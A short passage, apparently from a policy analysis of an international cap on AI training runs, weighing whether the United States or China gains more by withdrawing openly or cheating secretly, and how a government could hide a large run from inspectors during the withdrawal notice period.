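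If China left instead, it would gain less, because the United States could start on the same day and finish the larger run almost six months before China did. The side with fewer chips therefore has more reason to exceed the cap secretly than to leave openly, and would have more to hide from inspectors.

The side with more chips could also cheat during the notice period. If the American cluster began its larger run on 1 March, the day Washington gave notice, it would finish on about 26 June, before the withdrawal took effect. Inspectors would have to detect the run in the four months when the two governments trusted each other least. Under reciprocal inspection, the departing government could prevent detection by refusing the inspectors visas. It would be harder to shut out an international inspectorate without admitting that something was wrong, but Washington could still bar it from American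 data centres.
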